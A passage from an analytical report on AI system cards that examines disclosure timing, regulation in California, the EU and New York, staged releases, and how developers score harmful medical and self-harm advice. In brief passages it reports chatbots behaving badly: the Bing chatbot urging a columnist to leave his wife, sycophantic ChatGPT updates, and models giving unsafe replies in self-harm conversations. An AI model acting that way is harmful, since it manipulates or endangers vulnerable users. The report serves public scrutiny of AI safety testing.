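The 22 cards that Campsie and colleagues gathered average more than 21,000 words. Length is to some extent a sign of care, because a developer needs space to describe test conditions, sample sizes and limits. A very short answer, such as IBM's seven numbers, can convey very little. Mamirov and colleagues found the most extensive safety evaluations in OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and the most detailed reporting in Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5.

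However, documents can get longer without becoming more informative. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers to the Stanford index had become longer over the years, partly because the researchers had asked for self-contained answers. IBM, for example, gave its test results directly instead of pointing to another report. But in some of the added text, companies only acknowledged or justified a refusal to disclose information. Amazon did this for 33 indicators, Google for 30 and Anthropic for 27. Mamirov and colleagues conclude that neither brief cards nor long technical reports consistently give readers what they need.

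Length is therefore a poor measure of quality, although a very short document is a warning sign. A short note can help more than another page of scores. In the o3 card, for example, the smaller model o4-mini scores 0.93 for refusing requests for extremist propaganda, the lowest in its column for unsafe content. According to a note, the category had only 30 prompts and the model correctly refused 28, so readers can see that a single prompt moves the score by more than three percentage points.

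### Why developers withhold detail

Anthropic justified all 27 of its refusals by saying that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. It argued that details of training data could help attackers poison that data by planting harmful material in it. It also argued that figures on computing power, combined with a model's size and architecture, could reveal trade secrets and help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its approach. Its other reasons were that costs are confidential and that there is no standard method for reporting environmental effects.

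Wan and colleagues reply that companies can, with "minimal, if any, loss to security", describe how they protect a model's parameters from theft. Eight of the 13 companies gave such descriptions, including Anthropic and Google. The reply is a good one for general descriptions of security measures, but it doesn't settle whether Google could safely publish exact figures about its models.

The researchers can cite IBM against the argument that companies need to protect trade secrets. IBM earned all 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs, and even disclosed that its model cost about $10 million. The researchers conclude that differences between companies come largely from choice. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since IBM's model has 8 billion parameters and Google probably has more to lose by revealing how it builds a leading model. One company declined to take part because it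 considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses. That excuse is less convincing than trade secrets, because the three highest scorers also sell to other businesses.

The argument that disclosure could enable misuse is strongest for tests on weapons and hacking, where the questions themselves could help an attacker. The Stanford index awards its point for reproducible risk tests only if the developer publishes the code and prompts for all of them. A company that withholds dangerous questions therefore loses the same point as one that withholds harmless ones. A developer could instead publish the method, the number of questions and the score, and show the questions to auditors in confidence. Brundage and colleagues favour audits with secure access to information that companies can't make public.

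These arguments give a company little reason to hide how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice. Google's reasons, as listed by Wan and colleagues, concern data, computing power, architecture, costs, environmental effects and the model's distribution and impact, but not the results of safety tests. The researchers suggest a motive that would also explain silence about those results. High capability scores help a company sell its model, while published risks could expose it to lawsuits from customers who were harmed.

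## When disclosure came relative to release

Even a thorough system card does little for people who started using the model weeks before the card came out. Until 2026, American developers chose when to publish their cards, under voluntary commitments that set no deadline. California law now sets a deadline for the most powerful models, and European rules set one for reporting to the regulator.

### Voluntary commitments

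In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to publish a report on each significant new model they released publicly that was more powerful overall than the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Each report was to cover safety tests, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, but the commitments set no deadline for the reports. Eight more companies signed in September.

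In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to publish a safety framework, and to be open with the public about how they did so. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it is so commercially sensitive that the harm from publishing it would outweigh the benefit to society. They also agreed to explain the role of governments and other outsiders in assessing risk. Fortune (2025) reports that Google also committed in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Neither set of commitments carries a penalty, so a company that breaks them mainly risks criticism.

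### California, the European Union and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Every developer's report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all the required information satisfies the reporting requirement.

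SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of the harms that ordinary users face. It covers only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encourages individual users to harm themselves falls outside this definition, however often it happens. The law therefore sets no deadline for publishing results on most of the harmful advice and manipulation that developers test for.

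Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use. A limited release to customers counts, but giving the model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not. Developers also decide, in their own safety frameworks, how much a model must change before it needs a new report, so it's unclear whether the law would have required one for an update like the 2025 one that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

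The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk by the time they put it on the European market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 extra working days if the company sends an interim report and is acting in good faith. Signatories must always assess the risks of weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, the last of which SB 53 largely omits.

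The European public gets much less information than the regulator. Signatories publish a summary of the report only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details. A company can therefore meet the European deadline without its users ever seeing the safety report. The Act separately requires a public summary of the training data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

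New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's SB 53, after Hochul objected that the original was too vague. The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules and enforce the act. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the largest developers have the heaviest duties, as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Companies that follow SB 53 will already meet many of the act's requirements, unless the department's rules go further.

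California's attorney general can seek up to the same amount per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). An early dispute under the law concerned a company's safeguards, not timing. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the protections against misalignment that its own safety framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. The allegation was not a finding by the attorney general.

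Outsiders will find some kinds of compliance hard to check. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The office's first public summary of serious incidents, which will omit companies' names, is not due until 2027.

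### Release dates and card dates

The table below gives the disclosure lag for 14 releases, counted from the first release outside the developer, even if only selected users had access. GPT-2 predates system cards, so its disclosure date is the date of the post and paper in which OpenAI discussed its risks.

| Model or product | First outside release | First users | Card published | Lag in days |
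|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 14 February 2019 | Anyone | 14 February 2019 | 0 |
| GPT-4, inside Bing | 7 February 2023 | People on a waiting list | 14 March 2023 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Anyone | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | ChatGPT Pro subscribers | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Anyone | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Outside programmers | None | No card |
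| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Subscribers | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Anyone | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Selected organisations | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | Selected partners | 26 June 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Selected organisations | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Selected cyber defenders | 13 October 2026 | At most 13 |
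| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | Selected cyber defenders | None listed by 5 November | At least 8 |
| GPT-6.2 | Mid-November 2026 | The public | November 2026 | Same month |

Several of these releases are in the table because critics objected to them, so an average would exaggerate how late cards usually are. Even so, the gaps of several weeks were all before 2026. SB 53 may have helped close them, but it can't be the only cause. OpenAI published the GPT-5 card on the day of release in August 2025, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) came out alongside the model about six weeks before the law took effect.

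The longest lags had different causes. In one case, Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI announced the model. During that time, a *New York Times* columnist published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. By the time OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card, users had found a serious problem with long chats, and Microsoft had limited each conversation to five turns.

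OpenAI first released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, to subscribers who paid $200 a month. It published the system card on the day it extended access to cheaper plans. The lag between release and disclosure is 23 days counted from the first release and zero counted from the wider one. Counting from the first release can make a company that releases in stages look worse than one that gives everyone access at once, even though fewer people are exposed before the card is published.

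OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider the model to be a frontier model. It added some of the model's safety scores to a public web page a month after release. GPT-4.1 may have been less powerful than OpenAI's best models, but programmers could still use it to build products for the general public. SB 53 has since defined frontier models by a threshold of computing power instead of leaving the definition to developers, but outsiders still can't easily check whether a model exceeds the threshold.

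For Google's latest models, the lag between release and disclosure depends on whether "release" includes early access for selected users. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. Google opened it to businesses and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Argon's card has the same date on Google DeepMind's list of model cards. That is when Google published or last updated the card, so an earlier version may have existed, and the first version appeared at most 13 days after the defenders got access. Google gave the next model, Carbon, to selected defenders on 28 October. The list had no card for Carbon when its newest entry was dated 5 November. Google opened Carbon to the public on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon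 is now available*.

Whether such a gap would break SB 53 depends partly on whether the defenders were testing the model, which would not count as deployment, or using it to protect their own systems, which would. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) quotes Google's plan to gather feedback and adjust the guardrails, which sounds like testing. However, a security team given a powerful model would presumably also want to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. Google could also have met the requirement with a different document, since the report doesn't have to be a model card. OpenAI avoided this uncertainty with Astra by publishing the card on the first day of limited release.

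### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available for free on 25 March 2025 and described it as state of the art on a wide range of tests. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of powerful AI, reports that Google published no safety testing information at the time. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". The next day, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that there was no card because Google considered the release "experimental".

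Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, when it was calling the model a "preview". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and its lateness worrying. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", Fortune reported. It promised a more detailed technical report once the final version was fully available. The May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) presents this as a general policy, with one detailed report for each model family after general release.

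Google's position has some merit. A developer may still be changing a preview, so a long report could soon describe a version that nobody uses. Early users also find faults that the company can correct before it finishes the model. These are good reasons to publish a short card first and a full report later, but weaker reasons to publish nothing, especially as Google had finished its tests before the release and could have summarised the results on the first day. OpenAI published a card with the preview of GPT-5.6 the following year.

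The "preview" label also didn't change who could use the model or what answers they received. *Google breaks its promises*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that a model advertised as state of the art was clearly covered by the 2024 commitments. It adds that, without a card, outsiders couldn't know whether Google had done any safety tests. Google's statement to Fortune only partly addressed the second point, because it gave no test results.

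In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported their complaint that Google had released a model without key safety information. Google told *Time* magazine that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute only after releasing it on 25 March, so the institute could not have reported a problem before the public had access.

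The commitments contain no deadline, so a card published after 22 days may satisfy them on a literal reading. The lawmakers have a stronger case on the commitments' purpose, because the public used the model for three weeks without any published results. Critics complained more specifically that Google didn't explain the role of governments in its testing, even when reporters asked. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain that role.

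### What same-day publication allows

A card published on release day lets a hospital or school read about a model's known faults before deciding whether to adopt it. Researchers can compare the developer's results with the behaviour of the released model, and journalists can ask about missing tests while the company is still promoting the product. But same-day publication gives outsiders no time to object before the public has access. A card of average length in Campsie and colleagues' collection takes roughly an hour and a half to read, and much longer to check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. A specialist who found a serious mistake in a test would need days to confirm it and explain it to the developer, and many people would have used the model by then.

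Mistakes can remain in a card until after launch, as they did in OpenAI's Astra card. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, a detail that affects how far readers can trust the results. It fixed the health scores 19 days after publication. A review period before release might have caught either problem.

Some outsiders see a model before the public does. Google took part in the US government's voluntary process for reviewing models before release, according to Mills, and the Argon safety report has sections on independent external testing. These reviewers can warn the company before launch, but they usually work in confidence, and the company decides how to respond. Everyone else can comment before general release only if a card comes out while access is still restricted.

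### Staged release

OpenAI disclosed risks of GPT-2 before it released the full model. It announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

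*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes research done with outside partners between releases on misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of news articles written by the different versions. They gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two was a reason to think that releasing the full model would not make deception much easier than it already was. OpenAI also reported finding no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions.

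The experiment also showed that a developer's delay protects the public only until someone else releases a similar model. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University trained and released their own copy of the full-sized model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. A delay still gives defenders some time, and copying a leading model now costs far more than it did in 2019.

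Companies now stage releases by limiting who can use a model, and the stages are shorter than before. The US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and OpenAI told the government who they were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed 13 days later. Google also took 13 days to move from limited to general release with both Argon and Carbon. Anyone could read the GPT-5.6 preview card while only the partners could use the model. Argon's card is dated the day of its general release, so unless Google had published an earlier version, the extra time helped only Google and the defenders.

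Who benefits from a staged release depends on its purpose. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first limited Astra to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, and compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that OpenAI planned to keep the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities within a small group even after wider release. Limiting access this way makes sense for hacking because defenders can repair software before attackers get the same tool. It does much less to address emotional reliance, since a company's security staff are unlikely to use the model as a companion for months.

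In April 2026, Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Mythos Preview on the day that selected organisations got access to the model. It chose not to release the model to the general public because of its hacking abilities. Readers could learn what the model did in tests, but most of them couldn't use it to check the results. Restricting access protects the public but also keeps out most of the researchers who might find mistakes, so early disclosure is hard to combine with independent checking.

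### Use inside the company

A company's staff may use a model for weeks before the public knows much about it. According to Mills, Google's head of Gemini products said on 30 September that employees had been using Argon "in recent weeks", many of them for their hardest coding and research problems. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the card. The disclosure lag starts at the first outside release, so it excludes this internal use in both cases.

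This hardly matters for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since employees are a small group and know that they're using an unfinished product. It matters more for agents that can write code and reach other computers, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Afterward, OpenAI put stricter controls on internal use of Astra. It encrypted the stored copies of the model, monitored all the model's tool use, and let staff stop a task. It also paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. The public learned of these measures from the card, after the period of internal use had ended.

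Some models are never released. OpenAI said in September that it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra because of security problems, as Mills noted. SB 53 doesn't require a public report on a model that stays inside the company. The confidential summaries that companies send to California's Office of Emergency Services cover only catastrophic risk, and companies may propose a schedule other than the usual three months. Requiring public reports on every internal model would have drawbacks, since an early account of a model's hacking abilities could help rivals and attackers. But the public currently depends on companies to disclose information about cancelled models voluntarily.

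On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced limits on the release and internal use of new frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

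The pause on general release does the most to protect ordinary users, because it keeps them from using the model. It lasts until Anthropic decides that its filters are good enough. The other measures address dangers that begin inside the company, and their direct effect may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law under which a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which can use the company's voluntary delay to catch up.

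### Competition and haste

The disclosure lag doesn't measure how long a model was tested. GPT-4 seems to have been tested for longer than o3, although its card came later relative to release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about six months before it appeared in Bing, and spent much of that time testing and adjusting it. The card followed 35 days after the Bing release. OpenAI published o3's card on the day of release, 16 April 2025, but the *Financial Times* had reported a few days earlier that some testers had less than a week to check the model. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

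A card can be late for reasons other than rushed testing. Writing and legal review take time, and a company may put them off while it prepares the product. It may also want to avoid bad publicity during a launch. A company that rushes its tests can still publish a card on time if it reports fewer of them. The 87-day lag for GPT-4o's card therefore does not directly support plaintiffs' allegation in court that OpenAI compressed the model's testing.

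Launch dates can show that companies respond to one another. Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot the day after Google announced a rival, Bard, and OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Competition can also affect safety policy directly. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its revised Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is better evidence of competitive pressure than launch dates because OpenAI explicitly linked its own standards to rivals' releases, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has ever lowered a requirement for that reason.

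Developers released models in quick succession in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Such short intervals leave little time for new kinds of tests, especially of effects that take months to appear, such as emotional reliance. But models in the same family may share much of their training and safeguards, so a developer can reuse some of its earlier work. Companies also prepare several models at once, so the gap between two releases doesn't measure how long the second was tested.

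Competition hasn't always led to a quick release. In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's next major model would come in June. It never appeared, and Argon arrived nearly a year after Gemini 3. Mills reported that low morale at Google DeepMind was part of the reason for the delay, so caution doesn't account for all of the extra time. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is clearer evidence that a security problem can outweigh the pressure to launch.

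Outsiders could judge much better whether a release was rushed if each card said when the developer finished the released version, when each major test took place, and how long outside testers had access to that version. They could then see whether a test came early enough to influence the release decision. SB 53 requires only the release date, which developers already announce.

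## Developers' tests for harmful advice

A safety score for harmful advice is usually the share of a model's replies that an automated grader accepts. The score depends heavily on which conversations the developer puts in the test. GPT-4o scored 100% on one of OpenAI's self-harm tests and below 75% on another.

### From a written policy to a score

Developers start with a written policy. Suppose a company's policy forbids its model from encouraging anyone to stop taking prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor. Staff collect or write prompts that might lead the model to break this rule. In one prompt, a user might say they haven't slept for four days, feel wonderful and want help telling their family that they're going to stop taking their lithium. The developer runs the model on every prompt and saves the replies. A second language model, the grader, checks each conversation against the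 policy and marks the reply as safe or unsafe. If 188 of 200 replies pass, the score is 0.94 and the failure rate is 6%.

Under OpenAI's main measure, "not_unsafe", a reply passes if it contains nothing that the policy disallows, whether or not it helps. An irrelevant reply, such as a weather forecast for the sleepless user, would pass. Developers therefore also test how often a model refuses harmless requests. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI reported that the model avoided unsafe text replies 95% of the time and unnecessary refusals 81% of the time.

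Test conditions also affect scores. For the ChatGPT models it released in August 2026, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the product that way. As in its other safety tests, it left out the product's surrounding filters, so the scores measure only the model.

Graders also make mistakes, and when failures are rare, wrongly flagged replies can outnumber real failures. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are unsafe. A grader that catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the safe replies would report a failure rate of about 4.5%, and roughly two-thirds of the flagged replies would be harmless. Readers need the grader's error rates to correct for this, and OpenAI's tables of scores don't include them.

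### How the choice of prompts changes the score

OpenAI's older "standard" tests consist largely of plain requests for forbidden content. Its models eventually passed nearly all of them, so the scores no longer distinguished better models from worse ones. OpenAI then introduced Production Benchmarks, a harder set of tests drawn from earlier models' failures.

A single model can get very different scores on these harder sets. In its October 2025 addendum, OpenAI reported that the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.874 on conversations in which users expressed an intention to harm themselves, but 0.273 on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, so neither score shows how safe the model was in general.

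Tests built from prompts that older models failed tend to exaggerate how much newer models have improved. Suppose two models each give unsafe replies in 5% of conversations, though not always the same ones. If a developer builds a test only from the first model's failures, the first model will do terribly on it and the second will do much better, even though the two are equally safe. Developers still have a good reason to use hard cases, since a test that every model passes can't guide improvement. But they need to confirm a large gain on those cases with conversations chosen some other way.

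### GPT-4o on short and long conversations

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o gave no separate score for self-harm. OpenAI included GPT-4o's self-harm scores in the GPT-5 system card a year later, when the public had been using GPT-4o for almost 15 months. GPT-4o scored 1.000 for self-harm on the standard set of single-turn prompts. On the production set, which includes multi-turn conversations, it scored 0.735 for self-harm instructions, meaning more than one in four replies was unsafe.

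A perfect single-turn score shows that the model recognises a direct request and responds safely, but it shows little about how the model would respond to a person who mentions suicide in passing after weeks of friendly conversation. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, the parents allege that the harm developed over several months and thousands of chats. A test with one prompt and one reply could not have detected that kind of harm.

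The production prompts were also harder and closer to real use, so the drop from 100% to 73.5% doesn't measure the effect of length alone. To isolate length, a tester would have to put the same request in the first message of one conversation and the fiftieth message of another. Separate evidence does suggest that length matters. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It later built a set of long conversations in which failure was likely, and estimated that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable on them.

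### The October 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's update of 3 October 2025 is unusually well documented because the company measured its effect in three ways. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the addendum, reports that the company worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal replies, and others analysed or rated the models' replies. OpenAI used this work to refine detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, then trained the model further.

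The company tested the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. It also estimated the change in live use and had clinicians compare more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier models. The table gives failure rates for the automated tests and percentage reductions for all three methods.

| Area | Automated test, August and October GPT-5 | Reduction in automated test | Estimated reduction in live use | Reduction found by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
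|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% and 3% | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

All three methods point to a real improvement, but its size is uncertain. The clinicians saw the smallest gains. This may be partly because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. It may also be because OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance. An automated grader rewards a model for following the guides, but a clinician may think the guides are wrong.

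Clinicians also disagreed with one another. When two of them judged whether the same reply was desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. An automated score of 97% for emotional reliance therefore doesn't mean that any given clinician would approve of 97% of the replies.

The estimates from live use avoid the problem of hand-picked prompts, but a system that searches for conversations about psychosis will also pick up many that have nothing to do with it, because real ones are rare. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time, testing a million people will find 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 9,999 who are healthy. These false positives affect an estimate of how common such conversations are more than they affect a comparison between two versions,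 provided the search makes similar mistakes for both.

The updated version did worse on some measures. Its score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925, and its rate of false answers on a set of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

### Simulated users and the August 2026 release

In OpenAI's August 2026 tests with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 9.9% on self-harm, three times the 3.3% rate of the ChatGPT model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI described the increase as statistically significant, meaning it was unlikely to be due to chance.

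These scores are per message, so the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply is higher. If each reply had an independent 9.9% chance of failing, about 65% of ten-reply conversations would contain a failure, compared with 29% at the older model's rate. Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, so the real shares are likely lower. But a single bad reply may be enough to harm someone in a crisis, and per-message scores understate that risk.

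OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that it hadn't seen an increase in undesirable replies during "online experimentation", in which it tried the model with real users. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The explanation is partly reasonable, since real users are seldom as persistent as the simulated ones. However, conversations about suicide are rare, and a short trial could miss a change in how the model handles the worst of them. OpenAI didn't report how many such conversations the trial included.

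### HealthBench

A "not unsafe" score doesn't measure how good the advice is. OpenAI tried to measure this with HealthBench, which it introduced in May 2025. It built the benchmark with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own grading criteria written by physicians. The model has to write the best possible reply to the user's last message.

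Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points. For a question about chest pain, a reply might earn ten points for telling the user to call an ambulance and five for asking about other symptoms, and lose eight for suggesting a nap first. A reply that did all three would get seven of the 15 available points, or 47%. A low score can reflect missing information as well as dangerous advice, so a score of 55 doesn't mean that a model gives harmful advice 45% of the time.

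OpenAI reports scores on several versions of HealthBench. HealthBench Hard contains conversations that were especially difficult for models, HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on, and HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians. The scores below, out of 100, come from the August 2026 card.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
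| HealthBench | 51.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 31.4 | 28.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 95.5 | 94.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 54.0 | 44.1 |

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because a long reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On the main test, a reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, while a reply loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that length and gains 2.99 for every 500 below it. Sol's replies averaged 1,514 characters, so its raw score of 52.1 became 55.0. The adjustment is sensible, but it accounts for most of the reported progress on the main test, where Sol beat GPT-5.5 Instant by 3.6 points after adjustment and only 1.2 before it. The gain on HealthBench Professional is much more convincing, because it was nearly 16 points with or without the adjustment.

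An overall HealthBench score can also hide weakness in one area of medicine. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a study that tested 20 models, classified 610 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations as mental health conversations. That is about 12%, so a model could handle them poorly and still score well overall.

OpenAI tests separately for false advice, using difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grader with web access checks the replies and measures both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one error. The second figure can be far higher. If 2% of claims are wrong and each reply contains 20 claims, about a third of replies will include an error. Sol and Luna each made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on these questions than GPT-5.5 Instant. Neither HealthBench nor this test measures whether a patient would notice a mistake or act on it.

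### MentalHealthBench

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI published a similar test for mental health, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and judged replies by broad criteria fixed in advance. People also ask ChatGPT about difficult relationships, everyday stress and how to support someone they love. Bad advice on these subjects may do harm that a search for suicidal messages would miss.

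OpenAI's MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news brief. That is an average of about four criteria per conversation. The experts involved came from 22 countries, and the simulated users include teenagers, adults and carers. Synthetic conversations protect the privacy of real patients, but they may lack the confusion and repetition of a real person in distress.

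When a test covers a wider range of conversations, its average score is harder to interpret. A model that scored zero on emergencies and 80 on everything else would still average 76 if emergencies made up 5% of the test, so a reader who cares about suicide risk needs a separate score for emergencies. Ambiguous crises deserve attention too, since the independent research group Transluce found that newer models still struggled with them despite improving greatly in obvious ones.

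Because the test is open, outsiders can run it on any company's models and check the criteria. But developers can also train on the published conversations and raise their scores without giving real users better advice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on the test.

### Anthropic's and Google's tests

Anthropic's results show the same gap between easy and hard conversations. In December 2025, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single-turn messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of multi-turn conversations. When the model had to continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had handled badly, the figure fell to 70%. This last test is especially hard because a language model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already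 written.

The figures can't be used to rank Anthropic against OpenAI because each company wrote its own policies, chose its own prompts and set up its own graders. Anthropic counts appropriate responses, which is a stricter standard than counting responses that contain nothing unsafe.

Google publishes even less that outsiders could use for comparison. In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, it listed a change of −10.4% in violations of its text safety policies relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It didn't give either model's violation rate, so readers can't tell whether failures are common or rare, and it didn't report results for self-harm separately.

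### Tests for users under 18

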